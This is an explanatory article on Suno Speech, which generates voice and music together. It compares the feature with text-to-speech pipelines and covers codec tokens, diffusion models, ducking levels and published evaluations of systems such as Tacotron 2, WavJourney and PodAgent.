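# Suno Speech: generating voice and music in one model, compared with text-to-speech pipelines

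## What Suno Speech is and the basics of generated audio

Suno Speech is a feature of Suno, an online service that makes music with artificial intelligence. It turns written text into audio of a voice speaking over original background music. The company, also called Suno, opened Speech to all users on 1 October 2026 as a beta, or unfinished version. The company says one model produces the voice and the music in a single process (joint generation). The usual alternative is a pipeline of separate steps, in which text-to-speech (TTS) software turns the script into a spoken voice, the music comes from somewhere else, and a person or a program mixes the two.

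A listener may not be able to tell from the finished file whether a single model or a text-to-speech pipeline produced it. The difference is more noticeable when the user wants to change something or when something goes wrong.

### The launch and Suno's wording

Suno began with songs. Mikey Shulman, now its chief executive, started the company with Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg. All four had worked at Kensho, an AI company for financial data. According to Axios' *Gen AI music app Suno comes out of stealth* (2023), they had a team of ten and had been working for about 18 months when Suno made its public debut that December. Suno has since announced a funding round of more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion.

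Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, announced the move into spoken audio in *Introducing Speech (beta)* (2026) and described Speech as "the first audio model that generates voice and music together as one cohesive track". Suno's release notes, *What's New*, describe it as "the first model to create a speech and its soundtrack together, in one take". Both descriptions claim that Speech generates voice and music together and, separately, that it was the first model to do so.

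Suno's claim to generate voice and music in a single system rests on the singular word "model". The phrase "one cohesive track" alone could also describe a product that ran a TTS system and a music generator separately, then mixed the results before the user heard them. "In one take" is a recording-studio term for a performance with no later assembly, so it fits poorly with a hidden pipeline. Suno has therefore made a fairly definite claim, but outsiders can't confirm it from either text.

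The claim may still cover only the sound, not the writing of the script. A user can type a finished script or only an idea, and if they type only an idea, some system has to write the words before a voice can speak them. For songs, Suno has used a separate model, ReMi, to write lyrics, according to its older help page *Making Music*. Speech could well work the same way, with one model for the text and another for all of the sound. This is a guess, but it is consistent with everything Suno has written.

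Brody's examples are mostly domestic. People at Suno made meditations, poems, pep talks and bedtime stories for their children, turned friends' text messages into overproduced dramatic readings, and added epic scores to ordinary voice notes. The release notes also list hype speeches over stadium drums and grocery lists whispered in the style known as ASMR. None of these examples is professional narration, and Küstür (2026) observed in *Suno Speech konuşma ve müziği birlikte üretiyor* that Suno does not present Speech as a flawless tool for voice-over work or audiobooks. A small group of users tested it for a month before the launch, but Brody still warned that accents can wander and pauses can run too long.

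### What Suno has not disclosed

Neither the announcement nor the release notes describe Speech's architecture or training data, or give any test scores. Küstür looked for a list of supported languages, a length limit and an allowance for each subscription plan, and found none. Brody's joke about British accents implies that Speech supports at least English. Suno's song models work in many languages, but that is weak evidence that a new spoken-voice feature does too.

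The largest gap concerns v6, the music models that Suno released 22 days before Speech. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) does not mention Speech, and Brody did not mention v6. Shulman presented three models. The flagship, v6, is for paying subscribers and is meant to give precise, predictable results. v6-wild, also for subscribers, is more varied, and v6-mini is faster and open to everyone. Users can start a song from text, audio, images or video, and can ask in plain language for a change to one section or one word. Suno developed the models with the music companies Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe.

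Speech may be connected to v6. Shulman wrote that Suno would retire its older models and move entirely to the v6 generation, so it would be odd to launch a feature on a retired model three weeks later. However, Brody called Speech itself a model, and Europa Press' *Suno incorpora la generación de voz a su plataforma de música* (2026) took this to mean a new one. Speech could be both new and based on v6, because developers often fine-tune an existing model by training it further on new material. A version of v6 fine-tuned on spoken voice would fit all the published statements, but so would a model built from scratch. The dates don't help much either, since a month of testing before 1 October puts a working version of Speech at around the start of September, roughly when v6 was ready.

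Whether Speech runs on v6 also matters for licensing. According to KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, the v6 models let users generate music inspired by licensed work from participating artists. If Speech runs on v6, its background music may fall under those arrangements. If it doesn't, nobody outside the company knows what recordings it was trained on. The source of the speaking voices is unknown in either case. Suno's training data is already in dispute. The Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported at the launch that Universal and Sony still had lawsuits pending over Suno's alleged use of copyrighted music without permission, while Warner had settled and become a partner.

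### Availability and price

Speech runs on the web and in the mobile app. The *Suno Guide*, an independent user's reference updated on 2 December 2026, lists it as still in beta and available on all plans. Suno's release notes for the weeks after the launch list albums, shared workspaces, improvements to its editing software and a daily song challenge, but no changes to Speech.

No separate price for Speech has turned up. Suno sells credits, which users spend on generations, and the *Suno Guide* gives these terms as of 25 November 2026:

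| Plan | Price per month | Song credits | Song downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 50 a day | Occasional trial downloads |
| Pro | $10 | 2,500 a month | 20 a month |
| Premier | $30 | 10,000 a month | 60 a month |
| Platinum | $120 | 15,000 a month | 120 a month |

Annual billing is cheaper, at $8 a month for Pro and $24 for Premier. Music Business Worldwide reported that Pro and Premier subscribers could download unlimited songs until 3 September 2026, and that free users would get seven downloads in total from then on. The *Suno Guide* says the seven downloads apply only to accounts created before that date.

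A request for a song costs 10 credits and returns two versions. The guide's table of credit costs lists songs, separating a song into parts and several newer tools, but not Speech. If Speech costs the same as a song, a free user could make five requests a day and get ten recordings. Suno has not confirmed that rate or said whether a spoken track uses up a song download. The download question could matter more to someone who wants to publish the result, because Suno grants commercial rights only to paying users and only for the songs they download.

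Free users generate songs with v6-mini, and subscribers can use v6. If Speech is divided the same way, two people who enter the same script and description could get audio from different models, so their judgments of its quality may not be comparable.

### From waveform to codec tokens

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. A microphone turns it into an electrical signal, and a computer stores the signal as a waveform, a list of numbers called samples that each give the signal's height at one instant. Compact discs use 44,100 samples a second. That rate can represent frequencies up to half that number, 22,050 hertz, which is slightly above the limit of human hearing.

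At 44,100 samples per second, a minute of audio takes 2,646,000 samples per channel, and stereo doubles the count. A model that produced samples one at a time would have to predict every one of them. Most of those predictions would carry very little information about the words or the tune, because neighbouring samples are nearly equal.

Many systems therefore first compress the sound with a neural codec, which has two networks trained together on recordings. The encoder turns each short slice of the waveform, called a frame, into a small set of numbers. The codec then finds the closest match to that set in a fixed table, the codebook, and keeps only the match's position. That position is a whole number called a codec token, which represents the frame. The decoder rebuilds a waveform from the tokens.

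One token per frame gives a crude copy of the audio. A common remedy is to use several codebooks in sequence. The first token roughly matches the frame, and each later token encodes the error that remains.

Suppose a codec produces 50 frames a second, each covering 882 samples, and uses 8 tokens a frame. These figures are illustrative, as Suno's are unknown. A minute of audio then needs 60 × 50 × 8 = 24,000 tokens, about 110 times fewer than the samples in one channel. If each codebook has 1,024 entries, a token takes 10 bits and the minute fits in 30 kilobytes, compared with about 5.3 megabytes for a single channel of 16-bit samples.

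This saving reduces audio quality, because the decoder can only approximate the original, and any detail the tokens don't record is lost. A model that works with tokens can't sound better than its decoder allows, however good its predictions are.

### Autoregressive and diffusion models

An autoregressive model generates a sequence piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it. Language models write text this way, and the same method works on codec tokens. If the tokens are x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_N, and c stands for the user's instructions, the model treats the probability of the whole recording as a product:

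p(x₁, …, x_N | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁, c)

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can give a different recording each time. The system normally keeps each token it draws, and everything later has to follow on from it. A minute of sound in the example above would take 24,000 steps, or 3,000 if the model predicts all 8 tokens of a frame at once.

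A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it in steps into the finished output. Its training runs in the opposite direction. The developers take a real recording x₀, usually in compressed form, and blend it with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t sets the blend, from almost pure noise near 0 to an almost clean recording near 1. The network receives the blend and learns to estimate the noise in it. To generate new audio, the system starts with pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it, often for a few dozen steps.

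Each of those steps revises the whole clip, so the end of a sentence can influence its beginning, whereas an autoregressive model cannot revise audio it has already generated. However, the system usually has to fix the clip's length in advance, which is awkward for speech because the length of a passage depends on how the voice delivers it. Some systems combine the methods, using an autoregressive model to lay out the content and a diffusion model to fill in the acoustic detail. Any of these designs could match Suno's description of Speech.

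### Conditioning and prosody

The c in the formula above stands for conditioning, which means steering a model's output with an input such as a script, a voice description or a reference recording. The model trains on recordings paired with matching text and learns which sounds tend to go with which words. Suno Speech takes at least two such inputs, the text and a description of the voice and musical style.

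The script fixes nearly every word, while a description like "a calm older man over soft piano" fits thousands of voices and any number of piano parts. The model fills in whatever the description leaves open, using patterns in its training data and chance.

Much of what a speech model fills in is prosody, meaning the rhythm, stress, pitch and pauses of speech. The line "You're leaving tomorrow" is a question if the pitch rises at the end, can be a complaint about the date if the stress falls on the last word, and sounds like a threat if there is a long pause in the middle. Punctuation narrows the choice a little, but a writer has no ordinary way to specify a pause of 0.4 seconds rather than 1.5.

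Background music complicates this because it has its own timing. At 80 beats a minute, a bar of four beats lasts three seconds. If the voice rests for one bar while the piano plays on, the example codec still needs 150 frames and 1,200 tokens for the gap. A model that generates voice and music together has to produce the music during that pause and bring the voice back at a sensible moment, whereas a TTS system working alone only has to produce silence.

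### Mixes and stems

A mix is a single audio signal made by adding voice and music together sample by sample. If the voice has sample value v at some instant and the music has sample value b, the mix has the value m = v + b. A stem is a separate track that holds one component, such as the voice alone.

Combining stems into a mix takes one addition per sample. Separating them again is much harder because different stems can add up to the same mix. A mix value of 0.3, for example, could come from 0.2 and 0.1 or from 0.5 and −0.2. Separation software has to estimate the stems from what voices and instruments usually sound like. Suno offers such software for songs, and its release notes describe one tool that extracts a chosen instrument or voice and returns a second stem with everything else.

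A pipeline starts with separate voice and music tracks, or stems, and combines them later. Whether a joint model has stems depends on its design. One that generates tokens for the finished mix never has a clean voice track. But joint generation could also mean that a single model produces two synchronised streams, one for the voice and one for the music, and adds them at the end. *Making Music* describes Suno's songs as one audio file containing all the music and words, and Brody's "one cohesive track" suggests the same for Speech, at least for the file the user receives.

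## How a text-to-speech pipeline produces narration with music

Suppose a museum wants a short audio guide with piano behind the voice, and its curator writes this script:

> Dr. Nguyen lit the lamp at 16 Quay St. on 3 May 1921. It never went out.

The curator also wants a pause before the second sentence. A pipeline usually generates the voice first, because the length of the narration determines how much music is needed.

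### From script to pronunciation

A TTS system first has to work out which words the script represents. "Dr." can mean "doctor" or "drive", "St." can mean "street" or "saint", and 1921 is pronounced differently as a year than as a quantity. Text normalisation replaces such items with full words, as in "Doctor Nguyen lit the lamp at sixteen Quay Street on the third of May, nineteen twenty-one."

Some services do this only for certain kinds of input. Gemini-TTS, which Google offers to developers, accepts dialogue between several speakers as either structured or free text. According to Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini-TTS*, the service reads addresses and dates in structured text the way a person would, but reads free text exactly as typed. A writer using free text would do better to spell out the address.

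The pipeline next works out how to pronounce each word. English spelling is a poor guide, since "Quay" sounds like "key" and English speakers pronounce "Nguyen" in several ways. Pipelines traditionally use a lexicon, a large dictionary that lists the phonemes (distinct speech sounds) of each word, with rules for guessing the words it lacks. "Quay" becomes two phonemes, a "k" and a long "ee".

Older modular systems then predicted the prosody as explicit numbers. One component might give the k 75 milliseconds and the vowel 150. Another would predict the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the speaker's vocal folds vibrate, which listeners hear as pitch. It might fall from 120 to 100 hertz over the vowel. (These figures are made up but realistic.) An engineer could inspect and change every number, but each component took a lot of specialist work, and a mistake in an early one carried through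 to the end.

### From words to a waveform

*Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) describes Tacotron 2, a Google system that replaced most of these components with two neural networks. The first network takes the letters of the normalised script and predicts a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands over time. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, which matter most for understanding speech. The second network, a version of Google's earlier WaveNet model, turns the chart into a waveform.

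The first network produces one column of the chart for every 12.5 milliseconds of sound. The second produces 24,000 samples for each second of sound, so it turns each column of 80 numbers into 300 samples. If the museum's voice track lasts nine seconds, the first network produces 720 columns and the second produces 216,000 samples.

The first network is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each column from the ones before it. A mechanism called attention selects the letters to use for the current column and tracks which ones it has already covered, which makes skipped and repeated words less likely. At every column, the network also estimates the probability that the speech is over, and the system stops when this probability passes one half.

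Tacotron 2 has no separate step for setting durations. A word, or a silence such as the one after "1921", lasts as long as the network keeps producing spectrogram columns for it. This made the system simpler to build, but engineers could no longer lengthen a pause by editing its duration directly.

Tacotron 2 sounded much better than earlier systems. Shen and colleagues had people rate 100 test sentences from 1 to 5, with at least eight ratings for each recording. Tacotron 2 averaged 4.53, against 4.58 for recordings of the professional speaker whose voice it had learned. WaveNet with the older inputs, including predicted pitch and durations, averaged 4.34, and a system that joined pieces of recorded speech averaged 4.17. The test sentences shared some words and patterns with the training recordings, which may have raised Tacotron 2's score. When raters compared Tacotron 2 with the human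 recordings side by side, they slightly preferred the human ones, mainly because Tacotron 2 sometimes mispronounced words.

In another set of 100 sentences, the team found six with mispronunciations, one with skipped words and 23 with unnatural prosody, such as stress on the wrong word. On news headlines, Tacotron 2 scored 4.15 and the system with the older inputs scored 4.14, but Tacotron 2 had trouble with names.

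Many current systems predict codec tokens instead of a spectrogram, using the script and often a few seconds of a reference voice. Others use diffusion for all or part of the process. Training on many speakers often lets these systems imitate a voice from one short clip, whereas Tacotron 2 learned a single voice from 24.6 hours of recordings.

Newer systems can still depart from the script. *PodEval* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for podcast-making software, found that one open system, Muyan-TTS, sometimes repeated sentences and added words that weren't in the script. Another, Dia, tended to rush long scripts and occasionally cut sentences short.

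### Asking for a pause, a tone or a pronunciation

Writers have long controlled TTS systems with Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, by putting tags into the script. The tag `<break time="1s"/>` between the museum's two sentences adds one second of silence. Other tags give the phonemes of a word, mark a number as a date or change the speed and pitch of a phrase. In a modular system, each tag clearly corresponds to a particular step. For example, the phoneme tag overrides the lexicon, and the date tag guides normalisation. Not every TTS system accepts SSML, and those that do may support only some of its tags.

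Adobe Firefly, a collection of generative tools for images, video and sound, offers similar controls in an ordinary text editor. The user places the cursor in the script and adds a pause, which lasts one second by default and can be set to between 0.25 and 3 seconds (Adobe, *Add pauses to the speech text*, 2025). To correct a pronunciation, the user highlights the word and types how it should sound. Adobe's *Fix pronunciation in the speech text* (2025) gives the example "uhn-fer-GET-uh-buhl" for "unforgettable", and the curator could type "kee" for "Quay". The user can listen to the correction, then apply it once or throughout the script.

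Users also apply tone to highlighted words. Adobe's *Add tone to the speech text* (2025) lists four categories: neutral, positive, negative and expressive. These instructions date from October 2025, when the speech tool was in beta. Adobe made Firefly's audio tools generally available in August 2026, so details such as the three-second maximum may have changed.

Gemini-TTS relies more on plain language. The user chooses one of 30 voices and sets the overall delivery with a style prompt, such as a request for a calm documentary narrator. Tags in square brackets make local changes. The three pause tags, "short pause", "medium pause" and "long pause", give roughly 0.25 seconds, 0.5 seconds and a second or more. A producer who needs exactly one second may find it easier to cut the finished voice track between sentences and set the gap by hand, which is simple in a pipeline because the voice track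 holds only silence there.

The wording of the script also affects the delivery. According to Google Cloud, a frightened style works well with "I think someone is in the house" but has an unpredictable effect on "The meeting is at 4 PM." In the Gemini 2.5 models, a tag such as "scared" or "bored" changes the tone of the sentence, but the voice also reads the tag aloud, so Google Cloud advises users to put emotions in the style prompt.

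This may have improved in Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which Meshram and Gubin (2026) announced in April in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*. Google Cloud's prompting guide for the model lists "happy" as an ordinary tag and gives no indication that the voice will read it aloud. Batra (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, tried the model the day after the announcement and found that a whispering tag lowered the volume of one clause without changing the rest of the sentence. Tags that aren't on any official list, such as "like dracula", also worked. These results come from one user's handful of samples, so they are good evidence that the tags can work but weak evidence that they always do.

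Gemini-TTS accepts up to 4,000 bytes of text at a time and cuts off audio after about 655 seconds (just under 11 minutes), so the producer of an hour-long guide would have to generate it in parts and check that the voice sounded the same in each.

### Choosing or generating the music

The simplest source of music is a library of finished recordings. The curator searches for slow piano, checks that the licence covers use in a museum and picks a track, which is probably much too long for the narration. The curator can judge the track's quality before using it, but the music wasn't written to fit the narration.

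The alternative is a music generator with its own prompt, such as "slow solo piano, warm, 80 beats a minute, 12 seconds". Adobe Firefly works this way, with one model for speech, a second for music and a third for sound effects. Its music tool fits the track to the length and mood of the user's video. Users can also replace Adobe's speech model with one from ElevenLabs. This swap is easy in a pipeline because the music model doesn't depend on which system made the voice.

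A music generator that receives only a prompt and a length has no information about how the voice read the script. It might place a loud chord under "Nguyen" and a quiet bar under the pause. The producer can generate several versions and keep the best, describe the voice in the music prompt, or fix the timing by hand.

### Placing and trimming the tracks

Suppose the first sentence lasts 6.4 seconds, the pause 1 second and the second sentence 1.6 seconds, making a nine-second voice track. The piano plays at 80 beats a minute, so a four-beat bar lasts three seconds. If the two tracks start together, "It never went out" begins at 7.4 seconds, a tenth of a second before the third beat of the third bar.

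The producer can do better just by starting the piano 1.6 seconds before the voice. The second sentence then begins 9 seconds into the recording, on the first beat of the fourth bar. The voice stops at 10.6 seconds, and the producer trims the music with a short fade at 12 seconds, when the piano finishes its bar. This method requires knowing the tempo and where the first beat falls, so an automatic tool that only compares the lengths of the tracks would not find this alignment.

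The file formats may also differ. Batra got voice files from Gemini with one channel and 24,000 samples a second, while finished music usually has two channels and at least 44,100 samples a second. The mixing software converts the voice to the higher rate and places it equally in both channels. Conversion can't add detail missing from the voice file, so the voice will contain no frequencies above 12,000 hertz, while the piano may go higher.

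### Ducking and loudness

At a volume that suits the opening bar, the piano may be too loud once the voice enters. Ducking solves this by lowering the music automatically while someone speaks. The amount is usually given in decibels, a logarithmic scale, and a change of d decibels multiplies every sample by 10^(d/20). For a cut of 10 decibels:

10^(−10/20) ≈ 0.316

During speech, the pipeline multiplies each music sample by 0.316, so a piano sample of 0.20 becomes about 0.063. The mix is then v + 0.316b instead of v + b, where v is the voice sample and b is the music sample.

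Amplitude is only a rough guide to how loud something sounds, so producers measure loudness in LUFS, or loudness units relative to full scale. The measurement averages the signal over time and gives more weight to the frequencies that people hear best. Values are normally negative, and lower values are quieter. Turning a track down by 1 decibel lowers its loudness by 1 unit.

If the museum's voice is at −16 LUFS and the piano is at −20 LUFS, the voice is only 4 decibels louder. Ducking the piano by 10 decibels lowers it to −30 LUFS, which makes the voice 14 decibels louder.

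That gap is close to what listeners prefer. For *Preferred Levels for Background Ducking to Produce Esthetically Pleasing Audio for TV*, Torcoli, Freke-Morin and colleagues (2019) asked 22 people, half of them audio experts, to rate nine-second clips of German commentary over music or background noise such as traffic. Each clip came in nine versions with progressively deeper ducking. With music, the middle half of the non-experts' preferences ran from 6.5 to 15.4 units. The researchers recommended a gap of at least 10 units and treated 15 as a sensible upper limit. They also measured 12 television documentaries from the UK, Germany and France, where the gap between commentary and ducked music was mostly between 10 and 15 units.

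The museum's ducked mix is inside that range, and its original gap of 4 units is well below it. The range is a rough guide, because individual taste explained almost a third of the variation in the test, and listeners generally still rated a mix well if it was within 3 units of their favourite. The participants were mostly in their twenties with no known hearing loss, and the researchers expected people with hearing loss to need a larger gap, so a museum with older visitors could reasonably go past 14. Producers also have reason to distrust their own judgment, since the experts preferred gaps about 4 units smaller than the non-experts did.

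Ducking also has timing settings. The attack is how long the music takes to drop, and the release is how long it takes to return. The hold keeps the music down for a while after the voice stops, so it doesn't rise in every gap between words. Producers can also start the drop slightly early, so the music is already quiet at the first word.

These settings determine how loud the music is during the curator's one-second pause. Torcoli and colleagues used a hold of 1.5 seconds for half of their clips. With that hold, the piano would stay quiet through the entire pause, and the second before "It never went out" would sound soft and slightly empty. The other clips had no hold, and the attack, the release and the early start were 0.2 seconds each. The piano would then rise for 0.2 seconds, play at full volume for 0.6 and fall again just before the voice returned. The researchers found no significant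 effect of these settings on the preferred loudness gap, but they noted that timing is known to affect how enjoyable a mix is. The second version seems more promising for a dramatic pause, though a producer would want to hear both.

The last adjustment is the loudness of the whole mix. While the voice is speaking, the museum's voice and ducked piano together measure about −15.8 LUFS. This is within the range of −18 to −14 that Xiao and colleagues suggest for podcasts, based on recommendations from streaming services and audio engineers. European broadcasters aim for −23. Turning the whole mix down by about 7 decibels would reach that level and keep the 14-unit gap between voice and music.

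### Letting a language model run the pipeline

So far a person has made most of the decisions, but a language model can make them instead. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *WavJourney*, built a system in which the user types a short idea and OpenAI's GPT-4 writes a detailed plan for the audio. The plan lists every piece of speech, music and sound effect, with a description and a loudness for each. An ordinary program, the compiler, then carries it out:

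1. It generates the speech with Bark, an open model that Suno released in 2023, along with any other sounds that play in sequence.
2. It measures how long they last.
3. It asks the music model MusicGen for background music of matching length.
4. It adds the music underneath, starting at the planned point.

The instructions to GPT-4 contain examples with speech at −15 LUFS and music at −35, and a sample plan in the paper puts the music at −30. The music is therefore 15 to 20 units quieter than the speech, a gap at or above the upper limit that Torcoli and colleagues suggested for television. The published compiler has no ducking step, and each piece of music has one fixed loudness, so the piano in the museum's recording would stay faint during the pause. Background music also can't play on its own in this format, so the 1.6-second introduction would have to be a separate piece of piano music,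 generated without reference to the one under the voice.

Liu and colleagues tested WavJourney on 50 story ideas, from science fiction to educational programmes, and paid online raters to score the results from 1 to 5. WavJourney averaged 3.28 for how engaging the stories were, 3.52 for relevance and 3.04 for emotional effect. AudioGen and AudioLDM, two single models that generate general audio from a description, scored between 2.09 and 2.23 on the same questions. The pipeline clearly did better, but we can infer little about Suno Speech from this comparison, because AudioGen and AudioLDM often produced unintelligible speech, which made them weak baselines for storytelling. A single model built to read scripts would be a much harder test.

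The extra steps also took time and added ways to fail. On one graphics card, WavJourney took about 53 seconds to produce a ten-second clip, compared with 23 for AudioGen. GPT-4 wrote a usable plan for 47 of the 50 stories. When GPT-4 also did the compiler's job, 56% of the resulting programs failed, while the hand-written compiler had no failures. Language models have become far more dependable since 2023, so those failure rates are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers' concern about music still largely applies. A system that builds music from separate tracks has to make their beats, chords and melodies agree, and WavJourney had no way to check this.

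*PodAgent* (Xiao, He et al., 2025) extended the idea to discussion podcasts. One GPT-4 agent acts as the host and plans the interview, others answer as guests, and another turns the answers into a script. Another agent chooses the speakers' voices from a library of 222 English voices. Six people judged whether the voices in 40 podcasts suited their roles, and they accepted 87.4% of the voices. GPT-4 also writes speaking-style instructions for the TTS system, and nine listeners generally preferred the speech generated with them. For music, PodAgent reuses WavJourney's method.

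The complete podcasts did much worse. For PodEval, which shares several authors with PodAgent, Xiao and colleagues played excerpts to native English speakers. They compared PodAgent with podcasts made by people and with Google's NotebookLM, which produces two-person conversations without music. The average scores, out of 5, were:

| Question | PodAgent | NotebookLM | Human podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
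| Delivers information effectively | 1.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Speakers' expression | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Audio quality | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Music and sound effects | 2.4 | No music | 3.3 |
| Engaging | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Sounds human | 1.1 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Xiao and colleagues blamed the speech. PodAgent's TTS system generates each sentence without accounting for how the previous speaker sounded, so the conversation sounds flat. A pipeline can avoid this weakness by using one of the TTS systems that generate a whole dialogue at once.

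The music score is more relevant to a comparison with Suno Speech. A score of 3 meant neutral, so listeners felt that PodAgent's music slightly detracted from its podcasts, while the music in human podcasts helped a little. Volume alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the speech was louder than the music in every PodAgent sample and in nearly all the human ones. Irritation with the voices may have lowered the score, but weaknesses in the music itself probably did too. Xiao and colleagues had already acknowledged in the PodAgent paper that both the generated music and its placement needed improvement.

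## How one model can generate voice and music together

The music generators in WavJourney and PodAgent had no information about where the voice paused. A joint model could fit the voice and the music to each other, and so could some pipelines. Basic probability is enough to work out which pipelines could do this.

### Separate and joint generation

Let t be the script, v a recording of the voice and m a recording of the music. One script allows many readings, so a TTS system draws one at random from a distribution written p(v | t), meaning the probability of voice v given script t. A music generator that works from the same script draws from p(m | t). If neither has access to the other's output, the pipeline produces a particular pair with probability:

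p(v | t) × p(m | t)

A joint model samples the voice v and the music m together from one distribution, p(v, m | t), where t is the script. Generating each separately from the script samples from p(v | t) p(m | t) instead. The two distributions are equal only if the script already contains everything relevant to matching the music with the voice.

Suppose the voice in the museum's audio guide can pause either early or late in the script, with equal chance, and the piano should swell during the pause. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

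| Pause | Swell | Separate generation | Perfect joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Early | Late | 1/4 | 0 |
| Late | Early | 1/4 | 0 |
| Late | Late | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Separate generation matches the swell to the pause half the time, while the perfect joint model always does. The voice and the piano, each heard alone, are equally good in both cases, so a more realistic voice or a better piano sound would not fix the mismatch.

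A producer can reduce this problem by generating several pieces of music and keeping the best. With eight pieces, at least one will match 99.6% of the time. But if a script has five such pauses, each piece has only a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five, and at least one of eight pieces will do so only about 22% of the time.

This example is hard for separate generation because only one kind of music fits each reading. A soft, steady drone under a meditation suits almost any pattern of pauses, so joint generation adds little there. Joint generation should matter more for the dramatic readings and epic scores that Brody described.

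### A pipeline can do the same thing

This argument doesn't apply to every pipeline. The TTS system could finish the voice first and pass the recording to a music generator that takes both the script and the voice as input. The pipeline then draws the music from p(m | v, t), and the rules of probability give:

p(v | t) × p(m | v, t) = p(v, m | t)

The right-hand side is the joint distribution. In the museum example, the voice is equally likely to pause early or late, and the music generator then places the swell in the right spot every time. A system could also generate the music first and then a voice to fit it.

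Similar systems already exist for songs. *HAFM* (2026) describes one that converts a finished vocal into 50 tokens per second of audio, then generates the instruments from those tokens in three stages. Its developers ran separation software on existing songs to get matching vocals and instruments for training.

A shared plan can also coordinate the voice and music. If the curator decides on an early pause before any audio exists, and both generators accept that instruction, their outputs will match without the generators exchanging recordings. But a plan coordinates only what it specifies, and WavJourney's plans, for instance, left pauses within a sentence to the TTS system.

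Generating voice and music in one model therefore has no guaranteed advantage. Any advantage has to be practical, and a few are plausible.

The equation holds only if p(v | t) describes how people read a script with music playing. *MiDashengLM-Gen* (2026) points out that TTS systems generate speech without accounting for background music. A narrator working with a pianist might wait three seconds for a bar to finish, while someone recording an audiobook would probably move on. A TTS system trained only on recordings without music will rarely leave that gap, and the music generator can't add it afterwards.

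Training on several kinds of audio may also improve the voice itself. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model, *UniSonate*, on speech, music and sound effects, and found that it produced more expressive prosody than models trained on a single task. But a pipeline could use such a model only to generate the voice, so this supports broad training more than joint generation.

A joint model can also perform worse than a pipeline. In a hypothetical test, it might place 80% of swells correctly while a pipeline with a voice-aware music generator places 95% correctly. Both systems need examples of speech with well-matched music to learn how to match the two.

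In the closest published comparison for speech, *Dasheng AudioGen* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xiaomi reported that one model beat a pipeline on mixed audio. Their pipeline generated the parts separately and then mixed them. They did not test a pipeline in which the music generator received the voice, so the result doesn't show whether one model would beat that kind too.

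### Tokens for the finished mix

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) sorts most current music systems into two families, those that use language models to predict codec tokens and those that apply diffusion to compressed audio. Many newer systems combine the two approaches. A joint model of voice and music could belong to either family.

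The simplest design predicts tokens for the finished mix. An autoregressive model trains on complete recordings of voices with music, without any separate tracks.

Each token describes the voice and the music at once, so the model learns which sounds occur together. If the piano in the training recordings usually swells when the voice pauses, tokens for a loud piano with no voice will be common at those points, and the model will tend to reproduce them without needing labels for pauses or swells.

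The drawback is that a limited set of tokens has to cover every combination of voice and music. To distinguish 1,000 voice sounds and 1,000 musical sounds, two separate codebooks would need 2,000 entries in total, but a single codebook for the mix would need a million. Real codecs use several tokens per frame and approximate the sound, so the problem is less extreme, but they still lose some detail.

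In *YuE*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025) encoded and decoded about 1,000 songs and measured how much worse speech-recognition software became at transcribing the lyrics. When the vocal was about 8 decibels weaker than the accompaniment, the share of wrong words rose by more than 20 percentage points for the full mix, but by under 10 points for the vocal track alone. The increase was largest for metal and smallest for hip-hop.

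### Separate tokens in one model

A joint model can avoid this problem by giving the voice and the music their own tokens. There are two common arrangements.

In a parallel arrangement, the model predicts a frame of voice and a frame of music in the same step. With the earlier example codec, a minute of audio still takes 3,000 steps, but each step produces 16 tokens instead of 8. The model can also delay one track by a step. If it delays the voice, for instance, it can use the music playing at each moment to predict the voice frame for that moment.

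An interleaved arrangement alternates between the tracks, with a frame of voice followed by a frame of music. This gives the model a separate step for each track, but doubles the sequence to 6,000 steps a minute. Longer sequences take more computation and make it harder for the model to stay consistent.

YuE pairs one voice token with one accompaniment token in each frame. If vᵢ and mᵢ are the tokens for frame i, the model uses:

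p(vᵢ, mᵢ | earlier frames) = p(vᵢ | earlier frames) × p(mᵢ | vᵢ, earlier frames)

Like the voice-aware pipeline, YuE generates the voice before the music, but it does so one short frame at a time. The pipeline finishes the whole voice before starting the music, so the music can't affect the voice. In YuE, accompaniment from a fraction of a second earlier can affect the singing.

A model that generates separate tokens for voice and music may still give the user a single mixed track. In LeVo, a song generator from Tencent and several universities, the decoder takes both sets of tokens and produces one mix.

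### Diffusion over a compressed mix

A diffusion model can also generate the mix directly. The system first compresses complete recordings into sequences of decimal numbers, which do not have to match entries in a codebook. It then applies diffusion to those numbers and decodes the result into audio.

Many recent systems use a close relative of diffusion called flow matching. If x₀ is the compressed recording and ε is random noise, training blends them in a straight line:

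x_s = (1 − s) · ε + s · x₀

Here, s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording). The network learns to estimate x₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the recording. To generate audio, the system starts with pure noise and takes small steps in the estimated direction.

Compression makes generating voice and music together computationally practical. *YuE2* (2026), the successor to YuE, represents each second of stereo sound with 1,600 numbers instead of 96,000 samples. Each step updates the whole song, so the system can adjust the position of a pause and the music leading up to it together.

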